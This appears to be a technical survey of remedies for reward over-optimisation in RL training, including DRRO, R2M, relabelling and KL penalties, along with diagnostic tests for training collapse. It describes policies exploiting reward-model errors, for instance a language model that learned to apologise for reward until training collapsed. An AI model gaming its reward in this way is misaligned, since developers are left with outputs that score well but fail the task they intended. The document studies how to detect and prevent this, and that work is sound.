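Robust optimisation treats the reward model's scores as uncertain. Its standard form, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward. Suppose the true rewards for a prompt may differ from the scores $\hat r_i$ by a total of up to $\delta$, added up over all responses. The worst case is that the whole error falls on the policy's most likely response, so DRO maximises

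$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i$$

The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, not on which response it favours. With a large $\delta$, DRO therefore spreads probability evenly across responses, regardless of how the reward model ranks them.

Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret instead, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy for the same true rewards. They call this distributionally robust regret optimisation, or DRRO. If the reward model overrates everything, the policy's reward is low, but so is that of every alternative, and the regret can still be small. Under the same assumption about errors, the worst-case regret is

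$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i$$

For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two methods choose these probabilities:

| Allowed error $\delta$ | DRO | DRRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08 |

A language model has too many possible responses for this problem to be solved directly, so the training algorithm instead adds a bonus to the score of each sampled response. The bonus is largest for responses with a high $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$. In the example with $\delta = 2$, if the policy always gives the first response, the three responses have values of 0, 1 and 0. The second response gets most of the bonus and becomes more likely until its value equals that of the first, at probabilities of 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

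Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a chat policy with 0.5 billion parameters. In a separate test, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of response pairs. The table gives each method's highest gold score, measured as improvement over the starting policy:

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, gradual bonus and growing $\delta$ | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
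| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, bonus for one response only | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Standard robust optimisation (DRO) did much worse than plain PPO, even with both at their peaks. This fits the criticism that planning for the worst absolute reward is too cautious. The gap between DRO and the best version of DRRO may also be due to $\delta$, which an appendix describes as fixed for DRO, whereas the best DRRO version raised it as the policy moved away from its starting point. The simpler DRRO version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, was slightly worse than PPO, so robust regret alone was not enough to beat PPO.

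Wang and colleagues also prove that DRRO earns at least as much true reward as DRO when the reward model ranks all responses correctly. In that case, always giving the top-rated response would be better still, so the theorem shows that DRRO gives up no more true reward than DRO. It doesn't show that DRRO protects against wrong rankings. If the reward model overrates a rare response, the bonus can make that response more common.

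The benefit also depended on the reward model's quality. With a larger reward model that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, the methods produced similar results because there was little error left to exploit.

### New labels during training

The most direct remedy is to collect preferences on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning a small reward model on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model raised its agreement with the gold model from 73.6% to 85.7% of pairs. The main experiment used the fine-tuned version, and over-optimisation was more severe with the original.

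At the AlpacaFarm rate of about 30 cents per judgement, 20,000 human comparisons would cost about $6,000. One round of labelling may not be enough, because the policy can move to responses that the new labels don't cover. New labels also can't correct the raters' own biases.

Extra training on existing labels is cheaper but less reliable. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried this before training policies with GRPO. The extra training slightly improved the chat policies but reduced the win rate of a policy that summarised Reddit posts from 75.2% to 66.3%.

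### R2M and the policy's internal states

Huang and colleagues propose R2M, which updates the reward model throughout training without any new labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numerical representations that the policy computes while processing a response. An attention module condenses them into a vector $\hat H$, which R2M mixes with the reward model's own representation $H$:

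$$H_{\text{fin}} = (1-\omega)\,\hat H + \omega H$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the policy, so the original representation always dominates. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring response to each prompt, as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, as rejected. It trains the attention module and the final scoring layer on these pairs and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen.

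The paper's example of the problem R2M is meant to solve is a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise for reward and kept doing so until training collapsed. The example appears only as a captioned diagram, without measurements or details of the run, so it isn't evidence that R2M prevents this failure.

R2M's method of choosing training pairs gives some reason for doubt. If seven of eight responses apologise and the reward model gives the eighth the lowest score, R2M treats an apology as the preferred response and reinforces the error. If all eight apologise, the comparison contains no information about apologies.

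Huang and colleagues found that hidden states contain information about whether a response exploits the reward model. They manually sorted responses into those that did and those that did not. The average similarity of hidden states was 0.67 within the first group and 0.75 within the second, but only 0.45 between them. A reward model could therefore learn to tell the groups apart. However, R2M doesn't receive the manual labels, so nothing in its training identifies which group is exploiting the reward model.

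In the main tests, R2M produced better policies. The table gives win rates in per cent. The chat results are for LLaMA3-8B, with an adjustment for response length:

| Training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, frozen reward model | 29.5 | 75.2 |
| GRPO, updating only the scoring layer | 32.0 | 67.0 |
| GRPO with R2M | 35.6 | 81.0 |

Updating only the scoring layer also trains the reward model on its own rankings, but without the policy's hidden states. This improved results on chat but made them considerably worse on summaries, so self-generated labels are risky on their own. In a related chat experiment, replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced R2M's win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% for ordinary training, so the hidden states seem to supply useful information.

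R2M also uses a second loss, intended to widen the gaps between scores when all responses to a prompt score about the same. It standardises the scores within each group, converts them to probabilities and lowers the entropy of those probabilities. Standardised scores are the same whether the original scores differ by 0.01 points or by 10, so this loss can't directly enlarge the gaps and can only make one response stand out more from the others. Removing it lowered the chat win rate from 34.5% to 32.3%, so it probably helps for a reason other than the one given.

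In the LLaMA3 experiment, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after training, a surprisingly large gain without new labels. But the test responses did not come from a policy optimised against the reward model, so the result is little evidence of how well the model resists exploitation.

### Requirements and fairness of the comparisons

The remedies differ in what developers need before they can use them:

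| Remedy | Extra labels or gold scores | Extra models and computation |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | To choose $\beta$ | A frozen copy of the policy |
| Early stopping | Throughout training | None |
| Pessimistic selection | To choose $\beta$ | Many candidates per answer |
| Gradient regularisation | To choose $\gamma$ | A second gradient calculation per update |
| Ensemble | To choose the penalty | Several reward models |
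| DRRO | To choose $\delta$ and other settings | A frozen copy of the policy, if $\delta$ grows with KL divergence |
| Relabelling | New preferences in each round | Repeated reward-model training |
| R2M | To choose its settings | A small attention module and access to the policy's hidden states |

Gradient regularisation adds little computation in practice. In one maths experiment, it increased the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

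Of the results covered here, only those for the KL penalty and gradient regularisation include all three kinds of reward: trained reward models, checkable answers and language-model judges. Wang et al. and Huang et al. trained their policies only against reward models.

The instruction-following experiment by Ackermann and colleagues has the fairest tuning. They searched for the best strength of every regularisation method at each model size and tuned each method's learning rate. Wang and colleagues describe a search only for DRRO, covering five growth rates for $\delta$ and four settings for how widely to spread the bonus. They chose settings using the same gold model that supplied the final scores. None of their runs used a KL penalty, the most common remedy, so the results don't show whether DRRO is better than it. For R2M, the minimum weight $\omega$ differs between the two chat policies,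 which suggests some tuning that ordinary GRPO didn't receive.

The peak scores reported for DRRO and its competitors also depend on stopping each run at the best moment, which requires a gold model. A method with a lower peak but a slower decline could be better for developers who can't check quality often.

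## Telling critic exploitation from other causes of collapse

The cause of a collapse can't be identified from a success curve alone. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained a language model on maths problems, using a program to check the answers instead of a learned critic or reward model. In one run the reward peaked near step 200 and was close to zero by step 280. The success curve would look the same if the policy had exploited a critic.

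In Kazakov and Javat's run, the training reward fell, so the policy was not exploiting it at that point. A fall in a critic's estimates is harder to interpret in online training, because training on failed attempts may already have corrected the critic by the time anyone checks.

### Predicted values and measured returns

The most direct test runs the current policy for fresh episodes and compares the critic's estimates with the returns that follow. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, define the error as

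$$b(s,a) = Q_\phi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$$

and estimate the true value $Q^\pi$ from five simulated rollouts. Both numbers must measure the same thing. Nauman and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, which adds a term for the randomness of later actions to its values. A return that left out this term would make an accurate critic look biased. The discount factor and the treatment of time-outs have to match too.

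Small samples can hide moderate errors. If returns are 0 or 1 and half of the episodes succeed, the average return over 32 episodes has a standard error of about 0.09, so a bias smaller than roughly 0.18 (two standard errors) is hard to distinguish from noise.

If the critic's value estimates rise while actual returns fall, that is good evidence of exploitation. A gap between estimates and returns, as with basic OGPO's critics, is weaker evidence on its own, because an error that is equal for every action is harmless, since it doesn't change how the critic ranks them.

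An average error near zero doesn't clear the critic either, because the test covers only actions that the policy takes. A stricter version compares several actions in the same state. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) did this in *Zero Collapse* with a policy that learns to bid in auctions. An episode has five auctions, the rival bids 5, and the winner pays its own bid, so the most profitable bid is just above 5. Near the point where one run collapsed, they varied the current bid in a fixed state with two decisions left:

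| Current bid | Reference value | Value implied by the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | About 10 | About 0 |
| Just above 5 | About 15 | About −5 |

The critic ranked losing bids above winning ones, which pushed the policy towards losing. A test for overestimation would have missed this error, because the critic underestimated both kinds of bid. The result comes from one checkpoint of one run, so it shows that such an error can occur near a collapse, but not how common it is. The test that found this error also requires returning to exactly the same state, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a real robot.

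### Values on the policy's actions and on recorded actions

Another check needs no new episodes at first. In states from the dataset, it compares the critic's average estimate for the policy's actions with its average estimate for the recorded ones. A better policy should score higher, so a positive gap isn't suspicious in itself. A standard identity gives the improvement that a gap implies:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_D) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,Q^\pi(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_D}\,Q^\pi(s,a)\Big]$$

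Here $\pi_D$ is the policy that recorded the data, $J$ is the expected return of an episode, and $d_D$ describes how often $\pi_D$ visits each state, with later steps discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average gap of 0.003 implies the return has improved by 0.3. If fresh episodes show that the return fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the critic's estimates must be wrong.

The mismatch doesn't show whether the critic overrates the policy's actions or underrates the recorded ones. The identity holds only roughly for a replay buffer that mixes data from many old policies, and it is of little use with conservative Q-learning, which is designed to change that mismatch.

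### Changing the critic or the pressure on it

Comparing values can show that a critic is wrong, but showing that its errors caused the collapse requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

One way to test for critic exploitation is to freeze the critic and vary only the extraction strength, meaning how strongly the method favors actions the critic scores highly. Varying the number of candidates in best-of-N gives the clearest test because the policy doesn't train. When extra candidates made MolmoAct2's success rate collapse, neither a high learning rate nor exploration noise in policy training could explain it. Varying a cloning weight or QF3's clip width is less conclusive, since each value needs a new training run that could fail for reasons unrelated to the critic.

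The critic could still be exploitable even if success doesn't fall with more candidates, because a policy trained on the critic's gradient can reach actions that the frozen policy almost never proposes. Freezing the critic also removes the bootstrapping feedback loop, so this test can't show whether that loop caused the original collapse.

Replacing the critic with a more accurate one directly tests whether the critic causes the collapse. In a simulator, the better critic can use exact object positions, as in the OGPO experiments, where a policy that used images learned only when its critic used the state. If the collapse disappears, the original critic caused it, either because the policy exploited its errors or because its estimates were too noisy. If the collapse persists with a critic that is accurate on the policy's new actions, the cause is more likely to be the reward, the optimiser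 or exploration.

For language models, the equivalent check scores responses from successive checkpoints with a reward model that wasn't used in training. This model should have a different pretrained base and different preference data, because related reward models tend to make the same mistakes. A training score that rises while the independent score falls suggests over-optimisation, though the independent model may also score unfamiliar responses inaccurately. When both scores fall, unstable training is more likely. The result is hardest to interpret when both rise, because the responses may have improved or the two models may share a bias. Human judgements or checkable answers are then needed to tell which.

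### A baseline and a maximised critic

Many training methods contain a value network that the policy never maximises. In ordinary PPO, the network estimates the value of a state, $V(s)$, and the algorithm subtracts this estimate from the measured return $G$. The policy then changes along

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big(G - V(s)\big)$$

The subtracted term is called a baseline. Its estimate doesn't depend on the action, so its errors cancel on average:

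$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,V(s) = V(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. If a critic $Q(s,a)$ replaces the measured return, its errors differ between actions and don't cancel.

Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, A earns 1 and B earns nothing. A single weight sets the log-odds of A, so a positive update makes A more likely:

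| Learning signal | Update after A | Update after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured return, baseline 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Measured return, baseline 10 | −4.50 | +5.00 | +0.25 |
| Critic that scores A at 1 and B at 2 | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 |

The bad baseline makes individual updates about 20 times too large, which can ruin a run if the learning rate is high. More samples average out this noise, but with the bad critic they make the move towards B more certain.

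PPO usually falls between these cases because it mixes measured rewards with value estimates for later states, in a proportion set by $\lambda$. An error in the next state's estimate is weighted by $\gamma(1-\lambda)$ in the current action's advantage. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is about 0.05. The actor-critic in the auction study relied fully on the next state's estimate, so errors in it could reverse the ranking of bids.

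Even then, the policy can't collect such an error as reward. Without discounting, the one-step advantages over a whole episode add up to

$$\sum_t \big(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) = \sum_t r_t - V(s_0)$$

When the critic overrates a state, the error raises the advantage of the action that leads there and lowers the next action's advantage by the same amount. This gives credit to the wrong actions, but visiting the state doesn't raise the total advantage.

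Training a language model with PPO against a reward model involves two kinds of learned score. The value network's score serves as a baseline, while the policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score and can exploit its errors. OGPO also subtracts an average from its scores, but those scores come from its learned critics, so the critics' errors about individual actions remain.

### Learning rates and missing reward differences

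Kazakov and Javat's training collapsed with a constant learning rate but not with a schedule that briefly raised the rate and then lowered it. They attribute the collapse to large updates continuing late in training, when the estimated advantages had become unreliable. The evidence is weaker than the main text suggests. The main text describes an immediate collapse across all methods, but the appendix shows a single run that improved for about 200 steps before collapsing.

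Some failures in the same study also depended on how many weights were trained. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added weights, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. With everything else unchanged, accuracy on a set of hard maths problems was 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. Tuning the learning rate for each rank might have narrowed the gap. In runs with larger batches, the high-rank models stayed near zero throughout. A low final score alone doesn't show whether a model collapsed or, like these, never learned.

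These runs used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with its group's average, so a group in which every response earns the same reward provides no learning signal. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail 66% of the time.

Kazakov and Javat tested larger groups at rank 256, and accuracy was 2.3% with groups of eight and 6.6% with groups of 16. More samples didn't restore training, but the test wasn't very strong. If every problem were equally hard, a success rate of 2.3% would leave 83% of groups of eight and 69% of groups of 16 without a correct answer. Missing reward differences also explain why accuracy didn't recover better than they explain why it fell, since a zero update doesn't make a policy worse.

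*Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) reports a related failure in an algorithm that has no critic. The algorithm draws five past attempts at a time from a replay buffer and trains the policy to imitate the best $K$. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the algorithm performed about as well as GRPO and PPO with $K = 1$ or $2$. With $K = 3$, success peaked at around 40% and then collapsed.

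A batch with fewer than three successes makes the policy imitate some failures. If 40% of the attempts in the buffer were successful, this would happen in 68% of batches. But about 63% of the imitated attempts would still be successes, so imitation should still improve the policy on average. Something else probably contributed to the collapse, such as attempts in the buffer from older and weaker versions of the policy.

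### Loss of output diversity

A policy can also stop improving because it keeps giving nearly the same response. Entropy, the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses, measures how varied they are. In the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. When a run's entropy collapses and later explodes, Verma recommends first checking the entropy, the spread of rewards and the length of responses.

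The spread of rewards is a useful check because identical responses earn identical rewards, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. But low entropy doesn't rule out exploitation, since a policy that has found an overrated kind of response will also repeat it. Training again with an entropy bonus can distinguish exploitation from a simple loss of variety. If the learned score climbs just as high and success no longer falls, the loss of variety was probably the main problem. If the policy finds varied responses that score well but are still bad, the problem is the reward model.

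### Rewards with a sharp threshold

The auction study shows that a discontinuous reward can cause a collapse without a critic. Kumar and colleagues trained policies with REINFORCE, which uses only measured returns. The policies started with bids of around 10 and had to learn to bid less. At one learning rate, all three runs improved briefly and then fell to almost no reward.

Profit rises as the bid approaches 5 from above, so updates that improve the policy bring it close to that threshold. One further update can take it below 5, where it loses every auction and every return is zero. REINFORCE without a baseline then makes no update. If the average bid is 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest the policy allowed, a winning bid occurs about once in 3.5 million attempts. At 250 bids per training epoch, that is once in 14,000 epochs, and the runs lasted 500.

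Limiting the size of each update prevented these collapses, and REINFORCE then kept a high reward for 1,000 epochs in all three runs at every setting tested. The actor-critic still collapsed in two of its three runs at one setting and all three at another, even with limited updates and a smoother policy network. Oversized updates were enough to cause a collapse in this task, and the remaining failures are consistent with the finding that the critic could rank bids in the wrong order.

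### Exploration noise in robot fine-tuning

In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) trained a robot policy with PPO on seven simulated tasks at once. They varied only the noise added to the robot's movements during data collection. In one version the noise was fixed, and in another a network learned how much to add. The third version, which they call gated, adjusted the noise based on how unfamiliar the situation was and how well the policy seemed to be doing.

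They counted a task as collapsed if its success rate over the last five evaluations was less than half of its starting value. Average success across the tasks was 64.8% before training:

| Exploration noise | Runs with a collapsed task | Average success in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 of 3 | 31.6%, 47.2%, 51.0% |
| Learned | 3 of 3 | 31.7%, 16.9%, 26.2% |
| Gated | 0 of 3 | 58.5%, 56.4%, 58.9% |

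Average noise was similar in all three versions in the available logs, so the timing and placement of the noise probably mattered more than the amount. The evidence is weak. Comparing fixed and gated noise gives a p-value of 0.40, and with three runs of each, the p-value could not have been below 0.10. No version improved on the original policy's average success.

Averages also hide failures on single tasks. The fixed-noise runs that ended at 47.2% and 51.0% look similar, but only the first had a collapsed task.

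Update size may also have mattered. The main runs stored weights at low precision, which rounds away many small changes. Over three iterations, 96% of the weights in the network that produces movements did not change. Single runs at the same learning rate kept a more precise copy of the weights, so more of each update took effect. In those runs, three of seven tasks collapsed with gated noise and all seven collapsed with fixed noise.

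### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network can lose plasticity, meaning it becomes less able to fit new data as training continues. Warning signs include units that rarely activate and gradients that grow very large. High update-to-data ratios can worsen this loss, but they also allow critic errors to spread through more updates before new data arrives.

Nauman and colleagues compared these explanations by training soft actor-critic with 64 combinations of remedies on 14 simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. Some remedies target overestimation, such as taking the minimum of two critics. Some are general network techniques, such as layer normalisation, and others are meant to preserve plasticity, such as periodically resetting all the weights.

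Remedies for overestimation helped little and often reduced performance when combined with the other kinds of remedy. Taking the minimum of two critics helped with walking and running but clearly hurt performance on manipulation tasks. Resets were the most reliable remedy at a high update-to-data ratio.

Overestimation still had the strongest association with poor returns on the manipulation tasks and on most of the locomotion tasks. The exceptions were two hard tasks in which a simulated dog trots or runs. Overestimation was highest on those tasks, but the size of the critic's gradients correlated more closely with returns than overestimation did. The researchers suggest that overestimation predicts performance only after more basic learning problems are under control. Layer normalisation and resets also reduced overestimation, often more than methods designed to reduce it. The correlations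 pool runs with different remedies, so they can't establish which problem came first.

Nauman and colleagues compared different training methods and found that, on locomotion tasks other than the dog's, runs with more inactive units also had lower returns. Bu and colleagues had compared runs that differed only in their random seeds and found that inactive units predicted failure no better than chance. The two results can both be true because the studies made different comparisons.

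Resetting the critic can fix both exploitation and plasticity loss, so a successful reset doesn't identify the cause. A better test is to train the old critic and a newly initialised one on the same data with the same fixed targets. If the new critic fits the targets much better, the old one has lost plasticity. If both fit equally well but the policy still fails, the next step is to check the critic's estimates for actions outside the data.

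### Symptoms and deciding tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The learned score rises while success falls | Exploitation, or a reward that favours something other than success | Train with the exact quantity that the score estimates, or use an independent reward model |
| Success falls as a frozen critic chooses among more candidates | The critic overrates some of the proposals | Try several actions from the same state and compare the returns with the critic's ranking |
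| The critic's estimates are too high but success is stable | An error that is similar for all actions | Check the ranking of actions in the same state |
| Success falls while successful episodes get shorter | A reward that favours speed, or critic error | Check whether the measured discounted return rises or falls |
| The training reward itself drops suddenly | A high learning rate, or a reward with a sharp threshold | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with smaller updates |
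| The reward stays near zero from the start | Too few successes to learn from, or unsuitable training settings | Count the groups with mixed rewards, then try easier tasks |
| Responses become nearly identical | Loss of diversity, or exploitation | Retrain with an entropy bonus and score the responses independently |
| Some tasks fail while the average looks acceptable | Exploration noise, or interference between tasks | Evaluate each task separately and change only the noise, over many runs |
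| Learning stalls although new data keep arriving | Loss of plasticity, or critic error | Train a new network on the same data and targets |
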